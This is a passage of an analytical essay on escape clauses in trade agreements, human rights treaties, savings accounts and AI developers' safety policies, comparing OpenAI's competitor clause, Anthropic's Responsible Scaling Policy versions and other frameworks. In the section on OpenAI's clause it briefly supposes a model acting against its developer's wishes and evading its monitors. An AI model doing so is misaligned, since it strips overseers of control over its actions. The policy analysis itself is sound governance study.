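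Suppose continued cooperation is worth 12 to a government, and raising tariffs this year would gain it 2 in an ordinary year and 15 in a bad one. Without an escape clause, it cheats in the first bad year, because 15 is more than 12, and the agreement collapses. With a clause priced at 5, it keeps its tariffs low in ordinary years. In a bad year, it pays 5 to preserve something worth 12. If the price is 1, it uses the clause every year and the agreement achieves nothing. If the price is 14, it cheats in a bad year, since losing the agreement costs it less than the clause does. (In the full model, the 12 also depends on the price, because an agreement that everyone keeps escaping is worth less.)

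Rosendorff and Milner's model adds an upper limit on the price, because the government can leave the agreement, and too high a price can therefore destroy it. In the exchange-rate model, too high a price only made the rule rigid. Rosendorff and Milner also find that a government will pay without being forced to, because the other side will then keep cooperating. The international institution only has to confirm that the government has paid.

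In their theory, a moderate price for breaking a commitment can make agreements easier to reach and longer lasting, but this doesn't imply that governments promise more whenever the price falls.

### Did governments use the cheaper exits?

Governments had other ways to restrict imports. They could impose antidumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that foreign firms allegedly sell at unfairly low prices, and they owed no compensation for doing so. They could also press an exporting country to limit its own sales "voluntarily".

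Rosendorff and Milner count about 150 uses of Article XIX between 1950 and 1994, but more than 2,000 antidumping cases since 1970. In the United States, firms filed 92 safeguard petitions between 1975 and 1990, and only 13 industries received protection from imports. Rosendorff and Milner think officials turned petitions down because compensation and retaliation would have been costly at home.

The 1994 Agreement on Safeguards offers a better test because it reduced the penalty for using a safeguard. According to *Safeguard Actions*, a summary by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), a government may now keep a safeguard for three years without owing compensation or facing retaliation. The agreement also banned "voluntary" export limits. If the penalty had been the main obstacle, governments should have started using safeguards much more often.

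| Exit | Price to the importing country | Average use per year |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, 1950–94 | Compensation or retaliation | 3.3 |
| Safeguard, first five years of the 1994 agreement | Neither for three years, if the safeguard meets the conditions | 4 |
| Antidumping duty, 1995–97 | No compensation | 111 |

The last two figures come from Bown (2002), who calls the safeguard clause relatively unpopular and arguably underused. Antidumping was still easier to use in other ways. A government can aim it at a single country's firms, whereas a safeguard is meant to apply to imports from everywhere. Governments also have to loosen safeguards over time, and the WTO ruled against every safeguard it ruled on in its first decade.

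The 1994 agreement added another deterrent, a waiting period. After a three-year safeguard, a government must generally wait three more years before protecting the same product again, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, study governments that face political pressure only they can observe. They find that such a waiting period can raise expected welfare by discouraging false claims, much as a central bank is less likely to invent an emergency if doing so would limit its freedom the next year. The waiting period also does not harm the government's trading partners, whereas retaliation raises prices for consumers in the retaliating country.

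### Asking for proof instead of payment

Compensation was becoming rare long before 1994. The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a guide to how governments had applied the clause, lists 20 agreements or offers of compensation through 1987. Ten came in the 1950s, eight in the 1960s, and only two after that. Retaliation became more common, but it works best for large economies. A small country that shuts out American goods hardly affects American exporters and may do itself more harm.

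Krzysztof Pelc argued in *Seeking Escape* (2009) that the trade system had moved from escape clauses that let a government break its promise for any reason, if it compensated for the damage, to clauses that require it to show exceptional circumstances. Pelc's *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016) says such clauses aim to identify genuine necessity, since the rules can do little to control what a government does during the emergency itself.

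This challenges Rosendorff and Milner, who treat the price as what prevents abuse. If outsiders can check the trigger well enough, a high price is unnecessary and may only punish countries that really need the clause. Import statistics are easier to check than a central bank's forecasts because they are public.

But the statistics don't settle whether an injury is serious. In the early 1950s, Czechoslovakia challenged an American safeguard on women's fur felt hats. A GATT working party decided that a change in hat fashions was not in itself an unforeseen development, but that the size of its effect on competition was. It found that the data on injury did not "point convincingly in either direction" and gave the United States the benefit of the doubt.

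A further problem, which Buzard identifies in *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, is that industries can lobby harder because they know the escape clause exists, and so create the pressure it is meant to relieve. Rosendorff and Milner don't account for this, because they treat political pressure as unaffected by the escape clause. Buzard suggests that this lobbying may be why WTO rules tie safeguards to measurable economic conditions.

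### The American steel tariffs of 2002

On 5 March 2002, President George W. Bush announced safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of steel. They took effect on 20 March and were to last about three years. The United States exempted Canada, Mexico and most developing countries, among others.

Under the new terms, retaliation could normally begin only after three years, by which time the steel tariffs would be ending. This delay applied only to safeguards that followed a real increase in imports and met the agreement's other conditions. The European Union and seven other WTO members argued that the steel tariffs did not qualify, but they had to wait for a ruling. *WTO Agreement on Safeguards and Article XIX of GATT*, a legal commentary, notes a natural tension between the temporary pause on retaliation and the WTO's dispute procedure.

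On 10 November 2003, the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that the tariffs broke the rules. It objected, among other things, that the United States had counted imports from countries such as Canada and Mexico when it assessed the damage, but had then exempted those countries. The EU was ready to impose extra duties in mid-December on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Its list included citrus fruit from Florida and textiles from the Carolinas, both from states that mattered to Bush's re-election. Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December and said they had achieved their purpose.

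The United States therefore had more than 20 months of protection without owing anything for it, because WTO remedies apply only to the future. The penalty then rose abruptly from almost nothing to a level that would matter to a president. The EU also chose its targets with the election in mind, which turned a loss for the American economy into something closer to a personal penalty for the president.

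The threat of retaliation alone does not explain why Bush lifted the tariffs. American firms that used steel had complained about higher costs throughout, and steel producers were in better shape by late 2003. But the timing suggests that the threat mattered, because Bush acted less than four weeks after the ruling and days before the retaliatory duties were due, with more than a year of the planned tariffs left to run.

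In 2018 President Donald Trump used a different escape clause to put tariffs on steel, under a national security law that requires no proof that imports have surged. The EU called these tariffs safeguards in disguise and retaliated within weeks. Carefully setting how hard an escape clause is to use may achieve little if a government can use another one.

### Do states with an exit promise more?

In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt tested whether countries commit to more when they have an escape clause, in this case a domestic antidumping law. WTO members commit to tariff ceilings, known as bindings, and often charge less than the ceiling. Countries with an antidumping law were significantly more likely to join the WTO than countries without one, accepted tighter ceilings and charged lower tariffs.

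A country planning to open its markets has more reason to pass an antidumping law, so planned commitments may explain the law. Kucik and Reinhardt confirm that countries joining the WTO are more likely to adopt one. They use a statistical model that allows for influence in both directions and still find that countries with such a law tend to make deeper commitments. That result depends on the model's assumptions about why countries adopt these laws.

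A country may also have opened less than its lower tariffs suggest. If it cuts tariffs by five percentage points and then imposes antidumping duties whenever imports rise, it has partly replaced one barrier with another. Industry-level evidence from developing countries has not supported the claim that antidumping leads to further tariff cuts, and in some of these countries antidumping may have held such cuts back.

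Agreements outside the WTO show the same pattern but don't establish its cause. For *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (2015), Baccini, Dür and Elsig coded about 100 data points for each of 587 agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. Agreements that required more liberalization generally contained more escape provisions, but also more restrictions on their use, such as time limits on duties. Baccini and colleagues did not test which came first. They think negotiators usually decide how ambitious an agreement will be and add the escape provisions afterwards, which would mean that ambitious commitments led to the escape provisions.

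Similar trade commitments can differ in how much they restrict the use of escape provisions. In 1998, Turkey entered agreements with Slovakia and Hungary to remove all industrial tariffs within three years. According to Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, the Slovak agreement restricted every common escape provision, while the Hungarian one restricted only two. Turkish firms sold $64 million of goods in Hungary that year and $20 million in Slovakia, so Hungarian firms had more to fear from Turkish competition.

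Kucik's wider study of 330 agreements also finds that the make-up of the domestic economy strongly predicts how flexible an agreement is. Firms that compete with imports want their own government to have an easy exit, while exporters want the other country to have none. The price a government chooses may therefore reveal which industries have influence, but little about how committed the government is.

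### Who declares an emergency?

Several human rights treaties let governments suspend certain rights during an emergency, which lawyers call derogation. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the emergency must threaten "the life of the nation". The government must officially proclaim the emergency and notify the other parties to the treaty. It can never suspend some rights, including freedom from torture.

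*Emergency and Escape* (2011), by Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss, uses new worldwide data on derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007. Stable democracies and countries with strong courts were the most likely to derogate formally. Many other governments declared emergencies at home and restricted rights without using the treaty's procedure.

The governments that face the most scrutiny are the ones that invite more of it by formally derogating. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that a formal derogation gives a government time and legal room to deal with a crisis, and lets it tell voters and judges that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A derogation is useful only where voters and judges can punish a government that doesn't explain itself.

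Whether a government uses an override depends on whether it would lose less that way than by breaking the rule without one. Suppose any government loses 2 by declaring an override. If it would lose 10 from an undeclared violation because courts would strike the violation down, it declares. If it would lose only 1 because the courts obey the government, it violates the treaty without declaring. Making declarations more burdensome would then push some governments into undeclared violations and improve nothing.

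Declaring an emergency has real consequences for governments in countries with independent courts. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Britain derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In December 2004, its highest court ruled against the government by eight votes to one. Most of the judges accepted that an emergency existed, but the court found the detentions disproportionate and discriminatory because British suspects who posed the same threat stayed free. Parliament replaced the scheme a few months later.

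Whether states sign human rights treaties also depends on the consequences of breaking them. In *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (2007), Oona Hathaway examined more than 160 countries over several decades. Democracies with poor human rights records were less likely to join than those with better records, but a poor record made less democratic countries no less likely to join, because nobody at home would enforce the treaty. This is the clearest evidence among states that serious consequences deter the parties that expect to break their promise. It also means that a treaty can have many members because breaking it has few consequences.

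### Savers who choose the locked account

A saver who expects to be tempted may want a penalty for giving in. Beshears, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* (2020). They gave members of an American online survey panel up to $500 each to divide between two accounts. Savers could withdraw from one account at any time. They chose a goal date for the other, and the researchers randomly assigned each saver one of three rules for earlier withdrawals: a penalty of 10% of the withdrawal, a penalty of 20%, or a complete ban.

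When a restricted account and an unrestricted one both paid 22% interest, savers put less than 40% of their money into the restricted account if it had a 10% withdrawal penalty, roughly 45% if the penalty was 20%, and 56% if it allowed no withdrawals. Someone with perfect self-control gains nothing by locking money away at the same interest rate, so the pattern suggests that some people knew they would be tempted and thought a small penalty wouldn't stop them.

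When the restricted account paid a higher rate, the share that people deposited in it no longer rose with the penalty. The extra interest presumably attracted people who did not want to be restrained and saw the penalty only as a drawback. Whether a higher penalty makes people commit more therefore depends on who is choosing and what else they get in return.

The savers in the previous experiment had just received their money and were offered an interest rate no bank would pay. In a field experiment in the Philippines, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 bank customers an account that locked up their own savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% accepted. Its escape clause let customers withdraw early if they documented a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area.

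People do not always choose the right penalty. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered low-income savers in the Philippines an account in which they chose both a savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose a lot, but 55% of those who opened the account defaulted and lost money. John argues that many chose penalties too small to change their behaviour. Cukierman and colleagues had reached a similar result for governments, which can be worse off with a weak penalty than with none.

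### From savers to institutions

As with savers, an institution's response to a higher penalty depends on why it wants to commit. A party that mainly fears its own temptation may welcome a high penalty, while one that mainly fears outside shocks wants a penalty it can bear in a bad year. Trade ministers seem closer to the second case, since much of the pressure on them comes from industries they can't control. John's result should also apply to institutions, because their leaders can overestimate their resolve too.

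The savers' strong preference for the strictest account is harder to apply to treaties. A saver who locks money away gets the later benefit and bears any penalty for withdrawing it. A minister who signs a treaty may bind a successor from another party, while the benefits go to exporters or foreigners. The saver also can't renegotiate with the bank or leave the experiment with the money, whereas a government can amend a treaty, leave it or ignore it. Finally, a saver's decision doesn't change anyone else's behaviour. In trade, a country's promise is valuable because it persuades other countries to make promises in return, and they may refuse if that country can leave too easily.

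All this evidence also has a selection problem, because parties choose commitments partly by how likely they are to break them. If, for example, 50 reliable governments override a rule in 5% of years and 50 unreliable ones do so in 40%, the average override rate is 22.5% when the penalty is low and all of them sign. If a higher penalty keeps the unreliable ones from signing, the average among signatories falls to 5%, even if no government overrides the rule less often than before. Someone who looked only at the signatories would wrongly conclude that the higher penalty had sharply reduced overrides.

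Beshears and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared deposits, because they assigned the penalties at random. They would face it again if they compared withdrawals, since people who put money in a strict account may differ from those who put it in a lenient one. Nobody assigns treaties to countries at random, so the next best evidence comes from a change in price for parties that are already bound, as in the German court ruling of 2023 or the safeguards agreement of 1994. But the 1994 agreement also changed the waiting period and banned another way out when it cut the price.

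## What override provisions do AI developers' safety policies contain?

An AI developer's safety policy is a conditional promise. The company describes a dangerous ability that a future model might have, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It promises to apply specified safeguards if a model gains that ability, and to halt if it can't provide them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had policies of their own by the end of 2025.

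Several AI developers have reserved the right to do less on safety if their rivals do less, a provision called a competitor clause. Unlike the emergencies in the exchange-rate models, which were shocks that nobody had chosen, the trigger here is a decision by another developer, which may have a competitor clause too.

### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two capability levels in each area, High and Critical. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, where severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model opens a new route to severe harm, and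 OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one of these areas if a rival goes ahead with a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the clause, lists four conditions. OpenAI must:

- rigorously confirm that the risks have changed
- publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements
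- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The Framework adds that OpenAI must share information to back up the last claim. Its trigger is also wider, because a rival need only develop a risky system, while the post mentions only a rival that releases one. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can hardly confirm how well a company guards a model it uses only internally.

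OpenAI's reason for the clause is that its safeguards can achieve less when a rival offers a model without them. If OpenAI's model refuses to help someone with a weapon, that person can go to the rival. OpenAI's strict safeguards would then inconvenience legitimate users without preventing much harm.

This argument is weaker when the danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes. Another company's careless training doesn't make OpenAI's model any less likely to evade its monitors, so weakening OpenAI's safeguards would add a separate danger. The clause still applies in all three areas. The condition about overall risk should rule out such cases, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

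OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase in risk. Suppose a rival's model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 0.05 percentage points. OpenAI could reasonably call that small. But if five developers each added that much for the same reason, the yearly risk would rise from 1% to 1.25%.

The minimum safeguard also depends on the rival. On a hypothetical safeguard scale from 0 to 100, if OpenAI required 80 and a rival released a similar model at 30, the last condition would let OpenAI drop to 31. Other developers with the same clause could do the same. The clause therefore prevents a race below the level of the least careful developer, but might not prevent one to just above it.

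*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, argues that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly give no required level of assurance, and so don't amount to much of a commitment. If safeguards ordinarily only have to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has lowered that requirement.

The clause doesn't specify who decides, so OpenAI's ordinary procedure presumably applies. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for their advice. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. A fiscal rule would work similarly if the finance minister could suspend it alone and parliament could reverse the suspension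 afterwards.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The four conditions do not apply to this judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, with some redactions, so the comparison may become public. But OpenAI would not have to acknowledge lowering a standard, because formally it would not have lowered one.

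### Has OpenAI replaced the clause?

In its 18 August 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to reflect more capable models. It gave no date for the revision and didn't mention the competitor clause.

The competitor clause in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework still seems to be in force, because OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, still linked to the April 2025 version. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for the safety documents it wants to require before large training runs. It may or may not make the new framework part of the Preparedness Framework.

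The 2025 Framework doesn't specify adequate safeguards for models at the Critical level, which Astra reached. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the Framework before any of its models became Critical. It had also promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but the Framework doesn't require OpenAI to add them to the text. In August OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls, described in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but continued other work on the model.

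Although OpenAI could argue that it kept its promise by specifying and applying stricter controls, it wrote them when it already had a model they would apply to. A government that set its deficit limit after seeing the year's accounts would have similar freedom in choosing the limit, even if it chose a strict one.

### How Anthropic reversed the default

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, had an escape clause for an extreme emergency. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

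The exception in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy was broader and no longer required a rogue state. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The justification was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause doesn't require such lobbying, but Anthropic did not promise to remain more protective than the other developer.

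Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, because it had come to think that if one developer stopped alone, less careful ones could end up ahead. Version 3.4 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), dated 8 July, describes the earlier policy as a commitment to reduce risk whatever other developers did. That description fits the ordinary rule but omits the 2024 exception.

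Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. Appendix A lists the situations in which Anthropic does make commitments based on its competitors' positions.

If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

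A different commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own work until it can.

The appendix also covers cases where a competitor introduces a single better safeguard, at any level of capability. If Anthropic could adopt a similar one at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

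Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the safeguards by default, but a rival's conduct could excuse Anthropic from them. Under the current version, Anthropic is required to delay only if a rival's conduct meets certain conditions. The table compares what the two versions require when Anthropic doesn't yet have the safeguards that a very capable model calls for.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | October 2024 policy | Version 3 |
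|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Delay | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All those at the frontier have strong safeguards | Delay | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| At least one is going ahead without strong safeguards | Delay, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No commitment to delay |
| The evidence is unclear | Delay | No commitment to delay |

The last row matters most, because unclear evidence is likely to be common. Anthropic writes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of its scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgement. The old policy kept the rule in place when evidence was lacking, whereas the new one leaves Anthropic with discretion.

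The condition about strong safeguards also becomes harder to meet as more companies reach the frontier, since a single careless competitor means it isn't met. Suppose each competitor has an 80% chance of being demonstrably safe, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are demonstrably safe is 51% with three competitors and 33% with five.

Version 3 is closer to Obstfeld's pure trigger, which binds only while the shock stays within a band, than to a costly override. Anthropic's commitment to delay binds it in some competitive situations and not in others. Where it doesn't bind, Anthropic has nothing to override, so no penalty applies. This arrangement may be no worse. A promise to stop unilaterally may not have been credible, and a narrow promise that a company will keep can be worth more than a broad one that it won't. But a narrow promise has little effect if its conditions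 rarely hold.

### When Anthropic's commitments begin

The two commitments to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines by its effect on AI research. The model must either be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or coincide with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, meaning a doubling of the rate of progress that could plausibly be due largely to automated research. If a normal year brought the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase.

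The July 2026 revision clarified that total progress must speed up to meet the acceleration test. If other causes would have cut the pace of progress to 40% of normal and AI tools bring it back to 100%, AI is responsible for more than half of all progress, but the test isn't met. Anthropic set this requirement because the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may just stay steady. It concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define.

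Below that level, Anthropic is still constrained by its company plans, which don't depend on competitors. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. It has also kept the right to be more careful than the policy requires. When it issued version 3.1, Anthropic explained on its policy page that it can pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026), though this right doesn't add to the commitments others can hold it to.

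### Going ahead because others already have

Version 3 has a separate procedure for cases where Anthropic admits that risk is high but wants to go ahead anyway. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with others, it must also explain in the report how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its judgement, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

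Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, usually approve a Risk Report and any plans that follow from it. When the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust chooses some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. This extra approval is the nearest thing in the AI policies to the special majority of a fiscal rule. Its weakness is that the policy doesn't say who decides whether the comparison played a major role.

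Anthropic also gave itself a much broader way to depart from its plans. Each Risk Report describes the safeguards in place, and Anthropic promises either to follow that description or to track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in the next report. It should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Anthropic can deviate without an emergency or advance approval, and the public might not learn of a deviation for up to six months.

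Some of this information reaches the public sooner. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. For a model it uses only internally, it must do so within 30 days of recognizing that the model poses much greater risks than earlier ones.

Anthropic must get at least one outside review when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The trust must approve the reviewers, who see a nearly complete report and publish their comments, ideally within 30 days. Like the European Fiscal Board, the reviewers can criticize a decision but can't block it, and Anthropic may act before they finish.

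### Thresholds that move with the competition

The other developers' policies of 2025 contain less detailed reservations. Companies revise these documents often, so the wording may have changed since.

Google DeepMind's override provision is the most open-ended. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company argued that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not say how many others had to do so, how similar their protocols had to be, or what it would do instead of following its own. OpenAI's clause is more specific because it requires a particular rival and a particular kind of model.

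In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if the company couldn't reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise no longer applies once another company's model offers the same help. Microsoft's policy from the same month takes into account how much a model adds to what people can already do with available tools, including AI models that anyone can download. Amazon's threshold for weapons also counts only help that goes beyond publicly available research and tools.

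Whether a policy applies can depend on what a new model is compared with. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen with the tools of 2021, 10% with the best model already on the market, and 11% with a new model. The new model makes success eleven times as likely as it was in 2021, but only a tenth more likely than it is with the best existing model. If every developer compared new models with those already on the market, the risk could grow step by step without any single release crossing a threshold.

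A market comparison measures what a release changes, and a developer can reasonably object to strict limits on a model that adds almost nothing. But it also works as an override that nobody has to declare. The threshold moves with the market, so safeguards can be lowered without anyone deciding to lower them or acknowledging the change.

Fixed thresholds avoid this because a rival's release does not change them. OpenAI measures the High level for biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is whether a model can replace rare human experts whom a team would have needed with only the best AI models of 2023. Under xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025, the company's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic consider competitors later, when they decide which safeguards are enough,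 and they must explain at least some of those decisions.

### Who may change the policy?

A company that wants to avoid using an override can change its policy instead, which is easier than amending a constitution. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides, as with any other recommendation. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI reviews the Framework at least once a year, but the Framework sets no waiting period before a change takes effect and no deadline for publishing it.

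OpenAI needs the same approval to amend its policy as to override it, but only an override must also meet four conditions. Germany's debt brake is harder to amend than to override, yet the government eventually chose to amend it. If OpenAI didn't want to prove that its safeguards were better than a rival's, it could more easily amend the policy to remove that condition.

Amending the policy is harder at Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a change log. The trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, but the board only has to consult it about amendments. On paper, the board could therefore remove the trust's power of approval without its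 consent, though the trust's say over who sits on the board makes this less likely.

Anthropic has used the procedure often, issuing eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months of 2026. Many made small changes or tightened the policy. Version 3.2, for example, gave the trust more power over external reviews. Others relaxed it, such as version 2.2 in May 2025, which removed the requirement to protect certain models against theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that such theft mattered little to the risks in question.

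Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its safety policy shows how a breach can lead to an amendment. The company reported that it had completed a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months because Anthropic had found that the old deadline encouraged rushed tests. This reason is plausible, and the three-day delay did little harm. But European governments were in a similar position in 2005, when they rewrote deficit rules that they had just broken and thought were badly designed.

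Dwyer's condition for a revisable rule is that it rarely change over the period for which others plan around it. That condition is hard to meet here, because Anthropic's customers and competitors plan over months or years, and the policy changed about once a month in the spring of 2026. Kydland and Prescott wanted a two-year wait before a change takes effect, but none of the AI policies discussed here requires even a week.

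### What the law requires

California and the European Union have set deadlines for disclosing changes to safety policies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

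The deadline for publishing a changed framework is counted from the date of the change, so the public can learn of the change after it takes effect. A developer could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new terms on 15 March, and publish the new framework on 31 March. Anthropic's promise to publish changes by the date they take effect is stricter.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives regulators earlier access. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Within five business days of confirming an update to its safety framework, a developer must give the complete text to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models. Each update needs a change log explaining what changed and why. The public receives only a summary, and only as far as necessary to deal with the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,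 Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these duties, and Meta declined to sign.

It is less clear whether the laws cover the competitor clauses. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under the California law and its public summary under the EU Code. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also handles the California requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

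A developer could argue that it may change its voluntary policy without telling anyone, as long as it doesn't change the legal document. A regulator could reply that the law covers the protocols a company actually uses, whatever the document is called, and that weaker safeguards in the voluntary policy would make the legal document inaccurate. The regulator has the better argument where the two documents overlap, but its argument is weaker for a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, as a competitor clause may.

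Neither California's law nor the EU Code requires a developer to get permission before amending its framework. Both make overrides and amendments more visible, but the developer still decides when to use them.

### The provisions compared

The table covers the main provisions that depend on competitors. For Google DeepMind, it refers to the version of February 2025.

| Provision | Trigger | Decider | Disclosure | Minimum safeguard | Time limit | Way back to the rule |
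|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, competitor clause | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Chief executive or delegate, after advice; board can reverse | Public acknowledgement, with no deadline | More protective than the rival's | None | None |
| Anthropic, no duty to delay | No clear lead, and no strong evidence that all competitors at the frontier are safe | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report every three to six months | The company's own plans | None | The duty returns if the evidence changes |
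| Anthropic, comparison with competitors | Industry-wide risk is high, and the comparison plays a major role in going ahead | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | Risk Report with extra analysis | The company's own plans | None | The next Risk Report looks at the decision again |
| Google DeepMind, general reservation | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None | None |

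The most obvious omission from these policies is an expiry date, which the EU and German clauses have. OpenAI could lower a safeguard because of one rival's release and keep it low after that rival had improved its own safeguards. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports come closest to a renewal, since each must cover all the models then in public use. But if nobody acts, Anthropic's decision to go ahead stands, whereas the EU's clause lapses.

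The AI policies also have no repayment duty like Switzerland's or Germany's. A comparable duty might require an AI developer to restore the old safeguard by a set date, or to do extra safety work in proportion to how long the exception lasted. Parliaments have extended their repayment deadlines, so such a duty would be no guarantee, but a developer that extended its deadline would have to explain itself again.

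The policies do not require an outside body to confirm that the trigger has occurred, and they give no court the role that Germany's Constitutional Court played in 2023. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and Anthropic decides whether its competitors are safe. The evidence is also weaker than for fiscal rules, where statistical offices publish figures on output and deficits. Much of what an outsider would need to know about a developer's safeguards is confidential, and a developer that wants to use its competitor clause has a reason to think badly of its rivals.

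OpenAI has promised to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival that triggered the exception. This makes its clause stricter in one respect than most fiscal ones, since Germany and Switzerland set no upper limit on emergency borrowing. India's clause and the EU's defence clause do set limits, but these are fixed shares of GDP that don't depend on what other governments do.

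## What does it cost an AI developer to set aside its own safety policy?

An AI developer pays no fine for departing from its own safety policy, and it usually decides for itself whether it may. Any penalty has to come from other people's reactions. Staff might leave, customers might switch to a rival, outsiders might stop believing the company's other promises, a regulator might object, or the board might withhold approval. Lohmann's audience costs work the same way. There is little evidence, though, that AI developers face most of these penalties.

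### Who would punish the company?

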